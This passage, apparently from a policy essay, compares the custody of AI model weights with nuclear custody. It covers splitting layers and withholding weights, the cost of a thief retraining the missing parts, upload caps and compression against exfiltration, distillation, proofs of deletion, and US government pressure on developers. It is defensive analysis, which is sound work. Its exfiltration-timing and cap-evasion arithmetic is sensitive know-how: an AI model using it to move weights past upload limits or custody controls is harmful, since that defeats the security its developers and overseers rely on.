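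ResNet50 was easier to complete than AlexNet, at least up to 90 per cent of the original improvement. ResNet50 is a residual network, in which connections carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output. Martic and colleagues suggested that this spreads what the network has learned over many layers, so no single layer is essential. This suggests that splitting may also be less secure for language models, which have residual connections too.

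The figure of roughly 40 per cent for full recovery probably depends partly on when the researchers reduced the size of the corrections during training. They first did this after 60,000 batches of pictures in the original AlexNet training, and after 30,000 in retraining. Recovering 90 per cent of the improvement then took half as much training as it had the first time, for every layer and with no recorded variation. An attacker who reduced the corrections earlier might have finished earlier. Martic and colleagues called their results upper bounds and thought that much faster procedures probably existed.

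Even at 40 per cent of the training cost, a thief would spend less than by training the model from scratch. For GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, that would be about $31 million, which a state could easily pay.

Normal operation may also help the attacker. Rainbow was much easier to complete when the attacker had records of the trained agent's games. Martic and colleagues acknowledged that recorded activations might also help, but did not test this. The longer two parties run a split model, the more of this data they exchange.

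### Language models with missing layers

AlexNet has about 26 million weights, so a trillion-weight model is nearly 40,000 times larger. Later work on language models gives some idea of which layers are worth withholding, although most of it was not about theft.

*ShortGPT* (2024) reports that removing 27.1 per cent of Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, lowered its average score over a set of tests only from 47.78 to 41.22, but its summarising score fell from 19.40 to 0.67. Replacing the removed layers with small networks and retraining raised the average to 43.16 but the summarising score only to 4.89. A thief with most of a model may therefore have something that answers multiple-choice questions well but writes badly. The researchers were also trying to remove layers the model could spare, whereas a custodian would withhold layers it needed.

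Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, studied what to do when the machines that hold one section of a model fail during training. They replaced the lost section with a weighted average of its two neighbours and continued training, using models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion weights. The method could replace the first or last section only if its neighbour had already learned to do the same job. Because the models were trained further after the repair, the result does not show how hard it would be for a thief to repair a finished model with a missing section.

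The layers most worth withholding may not all be at the two ends of a model. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that five layers of a 30-layer model recovered within ten training steps. Six others, four of them well inside the model, recovered slowly or not at all, and two seemed to make the model worse. The parties would therefore have to test their own model before dividing it.

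### Copies taken at different times

A finished model's weights don't change, so a thief can copy Alice's layers in January and Bob's in June and put them together. Holders of a split key can prevent the equivalent theft of their shares by refreshing them. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar defense for model layers.

Suppose that in January Alice multiplies everything her layer sends out by 3 and Bob divides everything he receives by 3, so the model works as before. In June Alice multiplies by a further 5 and Bob divides by a further 5. If a thief combines Alice's January layer with Bob's June layers, the activations are multiplied by 3 but divided by 15, which makes them five times too small. The real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, folds them into the weights, and discards the record of them.

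In tests on models with roughly half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 such changes left prediction quality almost exactly the same. Making a change every 30 seconds added 3 per cent to response time and 10 per cent to memory use.

Long and colleagues designed the method for models run by many volunteers, each holding one section. A thief might keep rejoining under new names until he had every section. Suppose the model has ten sections, the system runs two copies, and the thief controls 1 per cent of the machines. By their formulas, he could expect to collect an unprotected model in about 50 periods. With a change every 30 seconds, his chance of collecting a matching set within a year is about one in 1.6 million.

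Those odds don't apply to two institutions that each control half the machines all the time. They would still be protected against a thief who combines old and new copies, but not against one who raids both sites within the same minute.

A thief could also retrain mismatched sections until they fit. Long and colleagues found that this took at least 60 per cent of the text needed to train the model from scratch. That falls short of the standard that *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) had set for such systems, which is that extracting the model must cost more than training it anew. Long and colleagues work at Pluralis Research and want volunteers to share the revenue from models that nobody can extract, so an outsider should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

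### Withholding a few weights from every layer

The owner can instead hand over most of every layer and keep a small but important part as a key. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, withheld the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest weights and set their values to zero. This cut an image model's accuracy on a 100-category task from 81.4 to 1.2 per cent, about the same as guessing.

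Models protected by three earlier locks of this kind reached between 76 and 93 per cent accuracy without the key after the researchers retrained them for a new task. Wang and colleagues prevented this by confining all later updates to the withheld weights, which kept unauthorised accuracy at the level of guessing.

They then gave an attacker the locked model and up to 20 per cent of the training data:

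| Task | Accuracy with the key | Best accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 types of clothing) | 92.6% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 types of object) | 91.3% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 types of object) | 88.9% | 6.1% |

These results look much better than those for missing layers. Martic and colleagues expected the opposite, because a common training technique already trains networks to work despite weights missing from every layer, so such weights should be easy to replace. But the attack was probably weak. A fifth of the Fashion-MNIST training set is 12,000 labelled pictures, and an ordinary small network trained on that many from scratch would normally score far above 28 per cent. An attacker who did worse than that gained nothing from the stolen weights, but also made poor use of the data. Martic's attackers had all the data. Wang and colleagues also tested only models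 that classify pictures or text, and they warn that models that generate text may behave differently.

Withholding 5 per cent of a two-terabyte model's weights means holding back 100 gigabytes, which an insider would find harder to smuggle out than a 32-byte decryption key. But the model doesn't work until someone restores the missing weights, and the machine they use then holds the whole model. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the missing weights in a trusted execution environment, but that protection again depends on the recipient being unable to attack the hardware.

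In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) release all of a model's weights but keep secret a key that unlocks additional abilities. The key specifies how to rearrange about 5 per cent of the weights. For a model with 650 million weights, it takes up about 13 kilobytes, which is small enough to divide by ordinary secret sharing.

Researchers taught a smaller model 400 invented biographies that it could recite only with the key. An attacker who retrained it on half the biographies recovered none of the others, and an attacker with 85 per cent of the key did almost as badly as one with 5 per cent. But invented facts are a favourable test for the lock, because nobody can work out one fictional person's salary from another's. The researchers also locked the ability to speak Spanish, which a thief could teach the model from Spanish text without the key.

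The method has to be part of the model's training from the start, so a developer can't add it to an existing model before a transfer. It also leaves the model's ordinary abilities open to anyone with the file. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security, and they found that private training leaves traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves.

### Computing on disguised numbers

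Two cryptographic methods avoid the question of what a thief could retrain, because no party can read any of the protected weights.

Secure multi-party computation applies secret sharing to every number in the calculation. If the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 17, three parties could hold a weight of 5 as the shares 12, 3 and 7, and an input of 4 as 9, 2 and 10. To add the two numbers, each party adds its own two shares. The results are 4, 5 and 0, which sum to 9. Multiplication is harder because each share of one number must be multiplied by each share of the other. Six of these nine products combine shares held by different parties, so the parties have to exchange disguised messages. According to Martic and colleagues, the secrecy is perfect if there are at least three parties and they do not collude.

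Homomorphic encryption lets one machine do the whole calculation on encrypted data. A toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying these ciphertexts gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, the encrypted form of 8, which is the product of 2 and 4. A practical scheme must also handle addition and be far harder to break. The recipient could then hold the entire encrypted model while several key-holders shared the decryption key and decrypted only the answers. They would need to be sure that what they were decrypting was an answer, because the same key also decrypts the weights.

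In 2018 Martic and colleagues cited overheads of more than 24 times for each multiplication under multi-party computation and more than 1,000 times under homomorphic encryption. If an unprotected model writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-word answer takes about 13 seconds. The same answer would take over five minutes at 24 times the work and nearly four hours at 1,000 times. Homomorphic encryption also multiplied storage by more than 1,000, which would turn two terabytes into more than two petabytes.

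Traffic between the parties may be a worse obstacle for multi-party computation. The cited figure was more than 16 bytes of traffic for each multiplication. At that rate, a model that uses a trillion weights for every token would need at least 16 terabytes of messages per token, which would take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabyte a second. This estimate is pessimistic because protocols that handle whole tables of numbers at once send much less, and many models use only some of their weights for each token.

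The 2018 figures are too old to settle whether either method is practical now, and they come from a discussion of training, which takes far more computation than answering a question. In 2025, however, Pattern Labs and Anthropic still considered computing on encrypted numbers unready for models of this size. An institution offered such a system should ask for a demonstration with a model as large as its own, over the network that will connect the parties. The result should be in seconds per token, because an overhead per multiplication leaves out the time the parties spend waiting for each other's messages.

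### One handover or lasting joint control

None of these methods improves much on encryption for a single handover. Nobody needs to run the model in transit, so the sender can encrypt all of it, and a thief then gets unreadable data instead of a damaged but partly working network. Withholding some of the weights is the easiest method to fit into a transfer, because those weights can travel separately, like a share of a key. Withholding them would help only if the encryption failed, and it stops protecting the model once the recipient puts them back.

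Splitting a model's layers between two parties suits a recipient who needs to use the model temporarily but should not keep it. A developer could lend most of the layers to a government evaluator for a month, run the layers that proved hardest to replace on its own machines, and disconnect at the end. The evaluator would then have an incomplete model and the activations from a month of use. This arrangement makes sense only if the evaluator has a reason to hold some of the weights, because the developer has to stay connected anyway and could run the whole model itself.

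Layers whose weights change regularly are currently the most practical way to maintain joint control over the long term, because they add little computation to running the model. They protect against theft from one party, or from both at different times, but a party with enough money can still use retraining to run the model without the other. Multi-party computation prevents this unless the parties collude. It is slow, but it may suit a small model or a few questions important enough to justify the wait.

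A facility on an isolated network can use layers held elsewhere only if it opens a connection to the party that holds them. Los Alamos put o3 on a machine with no link to the wider internet, so OpenAI could not have run some of the layers in its own data centre. Those layers would have had to run inside the laboratory, on hardware that OpenAI controlled but the laboratory's guards could reach.

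## How copying, detection and deletion differ for weights and warheads

Nuclear custodians developed their practices for an object that can be in only one place. If someone steals a warhead, the owner can start searching as soon as somebody notices the empty rack. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged and the model still working, so the owner may not learn of the theft until the copy turns up, if it ever does.

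Recovery is much less useful for stolen weights than for stolen warheads. If guards recover a warhead, the thief keeps only what he learned from it, but police who seize a stolen drive cannot know how many times the thief copied it first. Custodians of weights therefore have to prevent the copying, or make it so slow that someone notices in time to stop it.

### Copying in minutes or months

A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that number by the speed of a connection gives the time a thief needs to copy them:

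| Speed of the connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

A guard at the door does not change these times, because the thief may be in another country. A limit on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, therefore protects against theft over a network better than extra guards do.

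*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for capping the total amount of data a company's servers can upload. With a cap, even an attacker who had completely taken over those servers might be unable to get the weights out. Redwood left open whether a company could set the cap low enough to prevent theft and still serve its customers.

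A large company might not be able to protect its weights by capping how much data leaves its servers. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a LessWrong discussion, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap that let all the text through would therefore delay the theft of the weights by only about a day. But one participant objected that a thief who used the whole allowance would have to block every customer's answers for 24 hours, which someone would surely notice.

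A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity under the cap. If normal traffic is one terabyte a day and the cap is 10 per cent higher, he can take a tenth of a terabyte a day, so he needs ten days to copy one terabyte of weights. If the company compressed its text to a fifth of its size and lowered the cap to match, he would need fifty days. But if he could also compress the weights to a tenth of their size without ruining the model, he would need only five.

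None of this helps during a physical handover, because a drive bypasses the cap.

### Weighing plutonium and counting files

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors rely on accounting. Over a set period, they compare what a site should have with what it does have:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

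Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, ships 80 and finds 318 at the end. It should have 320, so two kilograms are unaccounted for. In a store of separate, countable items, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Some difference is normal at a plant that processes powders or liquids, because no measurement is exact.

Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, take samples for chemical analysis, count items and check seals. They can also estimate the amount of plutonium in a sample from the heat it gives off. When material moves between sites, the sender and recipient both measure it. If the sender records 100 kilograms and the recipient finds 95, they have to explain the five-kilogram difference.

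Inspectors use the "significant quantity" to decide how small a loss they must be able to detect. This is the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. If a plant measured 800 kilograms of plutonium with an overall uncertainty of 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity.

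These thresholds may be too high. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and that adopting this figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium threshold to one kilogram.

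Plutonium taken from a store reduces the amount that remains, so nuclear accounting can reveal a theft. No record of files can do this, because copying a model leaves the original in place. Suppose a company's log begins with one copy of a model, then records two new copies and one erasure. An inspector who finds two files will see no discrepancy, even if an engineer made another, unrecorded copy and took it home.

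Someone who steals nuclear material has to hide that it is missing. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the duration of an inspection. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so nothing is missing. Comparing the file's hash before and after a shipment wouldn't reveal the theft either, because a matching hash shows only that the file arrived unchanged, even if a courier copied the drive on the way.

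The IAEA had a similar problem when it discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states. In 1993 it began a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It now considers a state's nuclear activities as a whole instead of only its declared sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI. A complete declaration would list every large computing cluster and every large-scale use of one. This is more realistic than finding every file, because a cluster is harder to hide than a drive. But a thief can store a stolen model without a cluster, and running it takes far less hardware than training it.

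Chips could also keep part of the inventory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally record the weights in their memory, or a short hash of them, and ideally sign the record. It estimates that the technique is one to five years away. Such a log could help inspectors establish which models had run on those chips, but it would not reveal a copy kept only on a storage drive.

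The developer can still make a leak easier to trace by putting a slightly different hidden mark in each copy it sends out. If a copy surfaced, the mark might identify the institution that lost it. An ordinary inventory is also worth keeping because it can reveal a missing drive or an unexplained export, but a balanced log does not prove that no extra copy exists.

### Proving that a copy is gone

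The IAEA can stop safeguarding nuclear material once it is consumed, too diluted for relevant nuclear uses, or practicably irrecoverable. Destroying plutonium reduces the amount that exists, whereas erasing a model file leaves any other copies intact. A recipient who returns or destroys a model at the end of a contract can therefore prove much less than someone who destroys plutonium.

The simplest way to erase a drive is to overwrite it with other data. In its July 2025 draft guidance on erasing storage media, NIST advised against the old practice of overwriting many times, sometimes as many as 39, because the repetition adds very little protection. A more serious problem is that ordinary overwriting may not reach the whole drive. In NIST's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but the user can access only 900, so old data can remain in the other 124.

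Physical destruction avoids this problem if it is thorough enough. NIST's draft lists melting, burning and disintegration, but advises against shredding or pulverising drives for all but the least sensitive data. Shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts that a laboratory can still read.

If the drive has only ever held encrypted data, the owner can destroy the key instead, which NIST calls cryptographic erase. This typically takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the file. The owner must destroy every copy of the key, including backups. NIST warned against relying on the method if someone stored, or might have stored, sensitive data on the drive before turning on encryption.

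In a weight transfer, the key-holders store their key shares separately from the drive, so both institutions need rules for keys stored this way. According to NIST (2025), Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), published in final form in September, clarifies when an owner may be able to rely on externally managed keys for cryptographic erasure.

All these methods require the sender to trust whoever erases the device or to watch them do it. A proof of secure erasure is meant to remove both requirements. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a protocol in which a verifier seeks evidence that a device erased its memory while the protocol ran.

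In the earliest version, from 2010, the verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. The device must then calculate a short code from all of it, using the last bits received as the key. It can't begin until it has the key, so it has to store the random data, which overwrites whatever was in memory before. In some later versions, the verifier sends only a short random number, has the device fill its own memory from it, and then requires quick answers about what the memory contains.

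A device can cheat by having another computer do the calculation for it, so most designers assumed that the device had no outside contact. Bursuc and colleagues assumed only that any connection to such a computer is relatively slow, so that timed questions expose the delay.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three small devices of the kind used in household electronics and found them feasible, although a slow device might need several seconds. A one-terabyte model is more than two million times the size of the largest device's memory, which was 440 kilobytes. The guarantees can also be partial. In one example with 8 kilobytes of memory and 71 timed exchanges, the verifier could be sure of erasing only 90 per cent of the memory, and a cheating device still had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

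Gil-Pons and colleagues wanted to remove malicious software and did not try to prevent forensic recovery. Better protocols might work on a server, but they would still test only the memory the verifier knows about. A recipient who had already copied the weights to another drive could pass the test without cheating.

Quantum encryption offers a partial solution to this problem. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019), Broadbent and Islam noted that nobody can prove the deletion of ordinary encrypted data, because the recipient may have kept a copy. A certificate can convince the sender only that one copy is gone, according to the introduction to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020). Quantum states cannot in general be copied, so the recipient of a quantum-encrypted message can prove that he has given up the ability to read it.

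*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) considers senders who have no quantum equipment. It aims to keep the message hidden after deletion even if the decryption key leaks, but only from adversaries with limited computing power. A sender of weights might need to protect only the short file key this way. But the recipient would have to prove deletion before decrypting anything, because decrypted weights are ordinary data. At best, the method could show that a recipient who never opened the model can no longer do so.

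### Months in plaintext

A crew uses a warhead once, but a model in service stays unencrypted for months, so even a small daily risk of theft adds up.

Protection that looks excellent for a two-day journey may be poor for a year of service, because the risk accumulates. Suppose an attacker has one chance in a thousand of extracting the weights on any given day. The chance that the protection fails at least once over n days is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which is 0.1 per cent for a single day, 16 per cent for 180 days and 31 per cent for a year. The daily figure is invented, and days are not independent, since one newly published attack on trusted execution environments can put every machine of the same type at risk at once.

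This weakens hardware-controlled key release more than it weakens a split key used only in transit. The parties can reduce the risk by running the model only when they need it. A facility that ran it one day a week and wiped the decrypted weights after each session would have 26 days of exposure in six months, and about a 2.6 per cent chance of failure by the same calculation. That might suit an evaluator but not a laboratory whose scientists use the model every day.

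### Reaching the capability without the file

Someone who wants a model's abilities may not need its weights, because they can train a new model to imitate the existing one's answers, a method called distillation. Partly for this reason, Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets a company has to protect.

A limit on outgoing data does little against distillation. A billion tokens of answers, at four bytes each, take up about four gigabytes. Sending them out at one megabit a second would take about nine hours, compared with 93 days for the weights. At RAND's 2024 estimate of computing costs, generating them would cost less than $5,000. A billion tokens may not be enough to imitate a frontier model well, and the imitation would learn most about the topics the questions covered, but the imitator can keep asking questions.

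Key-holders and couriers are not involved when someone trains an imitator on a model's answers, because answering questions is the model's authorised use. Developers can look for customers who collect large numbers of answers and restrict their accounts. They can also withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, which probably gives an imitator less to learn from.

A rival could also steal the training methods. A method may fit in a few pages or in an engineer's memory, so two-person control of drives does not stop an employee from taking it to a new job.

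Nuclear weapon designs can leak too, but a state that has a design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is hard to make and inspectors try to track. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power needed for training. A rival with enough chips may also develop a similar model independently.

### How long a model is worth guarding

Custody protects a lead over other developers, so its value falls as they catch up. Openly published models reduce that value most, because anyone can download them. Once an open model can do everything a guarded one can, stealing the guarded one gives a thief little new ability.

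The length of a developer's lead over open models affects which controls are worthwhile. If open models trail by twelve months, a thief who copies the weights the day the developer finishes the model gains up to a year's advantage, and one who needs 93 days to copy them gains about nine months. If open models trail by only three months, the slower thief finishes too late to gain a lead, so a data limit that slows copying can make a theft nearly pointless even if it doesn't prevent it.

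The lag may be longer for some abilities than for others. An open model might match a guarded one at writing software but remain well behind it in biology, so the parties should consider the guarded model's most dangerous ability instead of its average test score. Developers may also stop publishing their best models. An older stolen model may still be useful, because a thief can train it further or study it to find weaknesses in related models still in service.

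Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses custody of them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) provides a contrast from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. A developer that had published its weights could not have withdrawn them from anyone who had downloaded them.

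Warheads keep their value much longer than model weights. A bomb built in 1965 could still destroy a city if it worked today and someone stole it, and plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The owners of model weights may need to keep them secret for only a few years, and good encryption should protect them for well over that time.

### Where weights are easier to protect

A stolen warhead is valuable even if it never explodes, because its plutonium or highly enriched uranium can be reused. The IAEA estimates that turning either metal into finished weapon components takes about seven to ten days. This assumes the thief has the facilities and has already built and tested the other parts of the weapon, so the estimate applies to a well-prepared state rather than a criminal gang. Encrypted weights contain no equivalent raw material, and even a well-prepared state can't use them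 without the key.

Key-holders can also destroy their shares of the key in another city, where the thief cannot interfere, whereas a warhead's protective devices have to work while the thief has the weapon.

Finally, the owner still has the original weights, so a false alarm only means repeating the transfer. Suppose that costs $200,000 in staff time and travel, and that a theft would cost the developer $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4. Destroying the keys is then worthwhile if the chance that a thief will otherwise obtain them is above about one in 390. A broken seal would probably justify it, and so might a courier arriving two hours late without an explanation.

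## Officials who can command or coerce the key-holders

Split keys and two-person rules depend on at least one key-holder being able to refuse. An official with lawful power over all the key-holders may be able to prevent any of them from refusing. Nuclear custody has the same limit, because the two-person rule binds the crews who carry out a launch order but not the president who gives it.

### What a launch crew may question

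A US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the agreement of Congress, the defence secretary or any general, though he would normally consult his advisers. Once he has identified himself with a code, a military command centre sends out the order, and the two-person rule takes effect. Crew members check that the order is genuine by comparing the codes in the message with codes they already hold. They do not judge whether the order is wise, and the message does not include the reasons for it.

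In the 1970s Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Officers have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order, but a launch officer with only a coded message and a few minutes to act has little chance of recognising one. In 1974, shortly before President Nixon resigned, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on an unusual order from the White House. This instruction had no clear legal basis.

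Key-holders check that a transfer request names the right model and recipient and comes from someone entitled to make it, which stops forgers and officials who skip a step. They also need to know whether they may refuse a proper request that they think is dangerous. If they may, they share the authority to decide on transfers. If the agreement doesn't specify this, each key-holder has to settle the question alone, probably while an official waits for an answer.

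### Orders to supply a model

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, is the broadest American power over private producers. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Act contains several powers that differ greatly in strength.

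The best-established power is the priority order, which lets the government go ahead of other customers for a product the company already sells. An AI company under such an order would have to give the government faster access to the same service other customers get.

The Act also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. It is unclear whether they can force a company to supply something it does not normally make, and by default the regulations let a company reject an order for such an item. Rozenshtein considered two possible demands on Anthropic. The first, supplying Claude without the contract's restrictions, might count as the same product on new terms, and the wording of the Act arguably favours the government on that demand.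 The second, retraining Claude to remove its safeguards, looks much more like a demand for a new product.

An order for the weights would raise the same question. A company that sells only model outputs over the internet could argue that it does not supply weights. OpenAI would find that harder to argue because it has already delivered a set to Los Alamos.

The Act carries criminal penalties, so a company that objects would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary order, which can come within days. This works reasonably well for a service, because the company can stop providing it if the court agrees. It works poorly for weights, because a ruling cannot retrieve a copy that officials have already decrypted.

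Another part of the Act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights. The reports don't include the weights, but officials could learn from them who holds the keys, and that information has been almost all that robbers needed to open a vault.

A legal order cannot make a key-holder do something the key-holder is unable to do. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and in one of those cases a magistrate judge refused, finding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger legal case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion. But if rebuilding a key requires two shares, a company with only one cannot rebuild it, whatever the statute says.

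Rozenshtein also pointed out that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. Congress had last extended the Defense Production Act to September 2026. The Act apparently remained in force after that, since Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked part of it on 22 October.

Officials can also apply pressure without issuing an order. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* reports that Trump called into a meeting of Nvidia's board in November 2026 to press for the return of the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who soon got his job back. The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* notes that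 a Pentagon official said those conversations never happened. Whichever account is right, a board that can change its chief executive under White House pressure can also replace a key-holder.

### The designation of Anthropic

Hegseth's deadline passed on 27 February without an agreement. That day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, notes that the Pentagon made the designation under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each in a different court and got opposite results.

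In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. She found the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest it truly feared sabotage.

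On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

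The majority also found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) said it received one letter on 4 March but did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic's products off its systems.

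The appeals ruling matters for custody because it based risk on what a supplier could do. The court looked for the potential to deny, disrupt or limit a function the government needs, whatever the supplier's intentions, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explained.

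On that reading, a developer's key share might be a supply-chain risk. If a model at a military site stops unless the developer renews its permission, the developer can limit the model's function by not renewing it. No court has ruled on such a case, but a developer that wants a share should expect the argument, and would probably have more success asking for a say over further copies than over the copy already in service.

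### The June export order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later it disabled both models for every customer, after the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to keep them from foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The order reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

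The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found nothing new in the method but called the breadth of the order unprecedented. The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

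Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, indicate that remote use of software is not one. The only rule written to control weights, from January 2025, no longer restricted anyone. Mayer Brown describes it as unenforced, while an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the department rescinded it.

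One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Before any ruling was reported, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

Officials had used a letter to stop a model in worldwide service, without touching a server, a drive or a key. Anthropic's staff stopped the model themselves, much as honest key-holders would carry out a formally correct order. The same kind of letter could stop a shipment of weights to another country.

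The order could also disrupt a custody scheme from within, because it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. An exemption on 26 June covered them, but only for Mythos 5. A company with a Canadian and a German among its key-holders might have found that neither could lawfully handle the model. Whether a single key share counts as controlled technology is unsettled, so a company should have qualified substitutes ready.

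### Voluntary access before release

Ten days before the export order, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order requires suitable measures to protect confidentiality and guard against insiders, and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

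It does not specify whether "access" means sending questions to the company's servers, which would leave custody with the company, or receiving a copy of the weights, which would require a full weight transfer for every major release.

How voluntary the framework is depends on what happens to a company that declines. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to entities the government had vetted. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took this and the action against Fable 5 as proof that the order had created an involuntary licensing system. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, has since said the government would likely impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate",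 according to Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing would rule out most of the proposed international arrangements.

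### Three holders and one government

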